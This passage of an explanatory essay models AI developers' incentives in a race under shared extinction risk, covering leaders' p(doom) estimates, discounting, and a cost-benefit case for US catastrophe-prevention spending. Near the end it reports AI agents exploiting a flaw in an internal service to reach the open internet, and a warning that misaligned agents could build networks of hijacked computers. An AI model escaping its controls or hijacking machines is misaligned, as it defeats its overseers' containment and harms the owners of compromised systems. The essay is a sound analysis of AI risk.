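A board that considers only the company's value would be much less careful. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, not counting its chance of a $5 trillion prize. Extinction would then cost the company $1 trillion, a fifth of the prize. Adding the lives of 5,000 staff at $10 million each, the figure used earlier for Boeing, raises that loss only to 0.21 of the prize. The safety level would be 0.30, compared with 0.25 if a disaster cost the board only the prize.

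At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $80,000 trillion, and the company bears 0.0013 percent of it. The American judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction far lower, at $600 trillion, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). He valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. By that estimate, the company's share would still be below 0.2 percent.

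The board would decide differently if it gave even a little weight to strangers' lives. Valuing each life at $2,000, one five-thousandth of the usual value, would add $16 trillion to its own loss. That would raise the loss-to-prize ratio to 3.4, enough for complete safety in the hypothetical race.

### How likely leaders think it is

In that race, every failure is a disaster. If the executive thought that one failure in ten would kill everyone and that the others would mean losing only the prize, the expected loss would fall from 8 to 0.8 times the prize, and the safety level would fall from 1 to 0.45. At one in a hundred, the safety level would be 0.27.

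In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives several other people's estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

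| Who | Estimate | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | "Doom" | August 2026 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | "Doom" | Before September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Before September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust | "Doom" | Before September 2026 |

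These figures are hard to compare because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Hinton himself calls such estimates a gut feeling. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a number like 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shendruk also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shows how easily the meaning of these numbers shifts. The estimates still help predict behaviour, since leaders act on their beliefs with or without good evidence.

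Amodei has stopped giving a single probability of disaster. On 12 September he told CNN that there was some chance of things going wrong but it was "not all that high", and that the risk would be very low on the right path and above 10 percent on the wrong one (NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*). In November he again rejected the idea of a fixed probability. An estimate that varies by path is closer to the kind used in a race model, because a developer's decision depends on how much its own choices change the risk. But without numbers for each path, outsiders can't check whether a company's behaviour fits its leader's beliefs.

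When developers disagree about the danger, the least worried one is the most likely to go ahead. Shulman and Thornley mention this effect in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* as one reason a race adds to the risk. If four developers shared Hinton's worry about AI and a fifth shared LeCun's skepticism, the fifth might well determine how fast the others move.

### If a rival would cause it anyway

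Suppose the executive values survival eight times as much as the prize, and racing raises the executive's chance of winning by 20 percentage points but brings a 10 percent chance of extinction. The expected gain from racing is then 0.2 of the prize, and the expected loss is 0.8 of it. If the rival would also hold back, and nobody would build the system, the executive does better by waiting.

If the rival would go ahead with an 8 percent chance of causing extinction, waiting lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.16 of the prize, less than the gain from racing, so the executive races. If the rival's risk were 12 percent, the risk of extinction would become a reason to race, as in Tan's saviour premium.

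Amodei makes a similar argument about other countries. He told CNN that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge of the technology and make disaster more likely. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he also opposes a complete ban, partly because authoritarian countries would build the technology anyway.

Shared risk also means that leaving a company does not protect the person who leaves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the two companies were gambling with humanity's future. His chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about the same as before, unless his warning changes what the companies do.

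### Time and future generations

The prize may arrive years before the catastrophe, so an impatient executive gives the loss less weight. A loss ten years away counts for 74 percent of its size at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and 51 percent at 7 percent. If racing carried a 4 percent risk and the rival would wait, the executive would hold back at the 3 percent discount rate and race at the 7 percent rate.

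Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2025 finding by Growiec and Prettner that people who face a higher existential risk discount the future more heavily, and so invest less in reducing that risk. For example, a 10 percent chance of extinction over a decade adds about one percentage point to the annual discount rate.

Leaders who care about other people's lives also have a reason to hurry. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If delaying AI by a year caused a third of those deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work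 could "greatly reduce the risk", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, the delay would probably save more lives than it lost.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, since extinction would also prevent their lives. With Posner's doubling, the year's delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.13 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who gave full weight to everyone who might ever live would accept almost any delay for almost any reduction in risk.

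### What the companies do

In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies have kept building more capable systems since. When CBS News asked Amodei in September 2026 whether slowing down meant that Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, he said it didn't, and that each generation needed proper testing. Altman wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

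The companies have also raised money to go faster. Anthropic had submitted a draft filing for a stock market listing by the time Amodei called for a slowdown, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development and infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI and Anthropic later delayed some training, but neither left the race.

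This behaviour does not show whether the leaders mean what they say, since the executive in the example values survival eight times as much as the prize and still races when the rival would go ahead anyway. Quartz reports that Amodei argued in a January essay that the prize was too attractive for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. Coxon denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt and says that senior people express more fear in private than in public. Outsiders can't check private conversations, so the clearest evidence would be how the companies behaved if a rule bound both them and their rivals.

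### A country's share of a global loss

A government racing to build AI also bears only part of the cost of a global catastrophe. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, China and India have between 17 and 18 percent each, and the United Kingdom has less than 1 percent. The American share would be larger in dollars, because richer people pay more to avoid danger and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output.

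Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only the benefits to its own citizens. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, they combine a 10 percent risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war into a total of at least 17 percent. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

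They propose a set of measures that includes better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that the measures lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, so the measures would save 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
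2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion. This is the higher of the two rates that the White House tells agencies to use.

Americans who are already alive would receive about 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The extinction row and the row with Posner's value of a life use the same method.

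| Assumptions | Benefit to Americans | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls 0.1 points, $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| The same as the first row, but the catastrophe kills everyone | $1.17 trillion | $2.90 |
| Risk falls 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
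| The same as the first row, but with Posner's $50,000 a life | $4.6 billion | $0.01 |

The United States bears a small share of the damage, but its own loss is large enough to justify the spending. At most $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance. Under the assumptions in the first row, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000.

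Other countries would benefit too, so they might share the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions, it would cost more than it is worth to the United States alone. But if the European Union's 450 million people valued their safety even half as much as Americans do, the combined benefit would be worth about $1.1 trillion.

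### How far the calculation can be trusted

Shulman and Thornley judge the 0.1-point reduction plausible and defend it as a low bar, but nobody has measured the effect. The spending would break even at a reduction of 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the AI estimates are the most speculative of the three. Ord's 10 percent includes outcomes that destroy humanity's long-term potential without killing 5 billion people, so it may overstate the risk of death.

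The argument may still hold with a much lower estimate of the danger. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a forum post, repeats the exercise with the low forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk and still finds a case for high spending, if there are cost-effective ways to reduce the risk. Its author describes the work as unsophisticated and unchecked.

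The value of a life matters much more, as the last row of the table shows. *The Black Hole Case* criticises Posner for pricing extinction by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk would not accept certain death for $10 million. This objection is weaker against Shulman and Thornley, because their measures change each American's risk by only about 0.055 percentage points. It is stronger against using the same price for a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction.

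Another objection is that ordinary accounting does not work for extinction. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats harm that lasts forever as infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But if both racing and holding back carry some chance of ruin, both are infinitely bad and the rule can't rank them. Choosing whichever has the lower chance of ruin would solve that problem, but it would mean accepting any loss to people alive today, however large.

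Shulman and Thornley raise the same problem with longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. If the loss of all future generations matters overwhelmingly, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley would instead let voters decide how much to pay for the future. If Americans gave an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization.

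Discounting also gives little weight to future generations. A loss 100 years away counts for 5 percent of its value at a 3 percent rate and 0.1 percent at 7 percent. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) therefore uses a rate of zero in its main calculation and values every generation equally. That would strengthen the case for prevention, but it departs from the rules US agencies follow.

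Officials don't necessarily act on a calculation, even a sound one. Each person who campaigns for a safer world bears a large part of the burden but receives a tiny part of the benefit, and voters seldom reward politicians for preventing disasters they have never heard of.

The main limit of applying Shulman and Thornley's argument to the race is that it justifies spending money, whereas a country that slows down may also give up the prize. Under the extinction row's assumptions, lowering the risk by a full percentage point would be worth about $12 trillion to Americans, or around 40 percent of a year's output. A government that expected to gain more than that from winning would keep racing. Alberto quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which treats the prize as all that matters.

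### When people survive

A developer can lose control of its AI without everyone dying. In July's Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. People stopped them, and the harm was small. In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

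After such a disaster, courts could still award damages and customers could still leave for rivals. Suppose the company from the earlier example loses half its $1 trillion value because customers leave and governments withdraw permission to operate. There is also a 50 percent chance that a court makes it pay for the harm, up to the $500 billion it has left. The prize is still $5 trillion. The safety levels come from the invented race and rest on the assumptions that a survivable disaster costs the rival nothing and that extinction costs both companies the same.

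| Harm to outsiders | Own loss a | Internalized share a/M | Loss-to-prize ratio a/B | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $650 billion | 81% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| $10 trillion | $750 billion | 7% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Everyone dies ($80,000 trillion) | $1.05 trillion | 0.0013% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The board takes the least care when the disaster is extinction, even though it loses the most, because its rival would lose just as much. If governments responded to a $10 trillion disaster by shutting down the whole industry, the rival would again lose as much as the board, and the safety level would fall from 0.38 to 0.29. The executive who values survival at eight times the prize would choose complete safety in the last row, but might care no more than the board about a disaster that people survive.

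The 50 percent chance of payment is a guess. Escaped agents might hide which company built them or blend in with criminals' software, which would make the developer as hard to identify as in a case of misuse. If the agents could not be removed, they would keep causing damage after the company went bankrupt, and its owners would pay for none of that later damage.

People might also survive but permanently lose control of their society. The owners could then lose their wealth and influence but keep their lives. Their rivals would probably be in the same position, so this outcome, like extinction, is a shared risk. But the people who decide would lose less personally than they would in an extinction, so the risk discourages them less.
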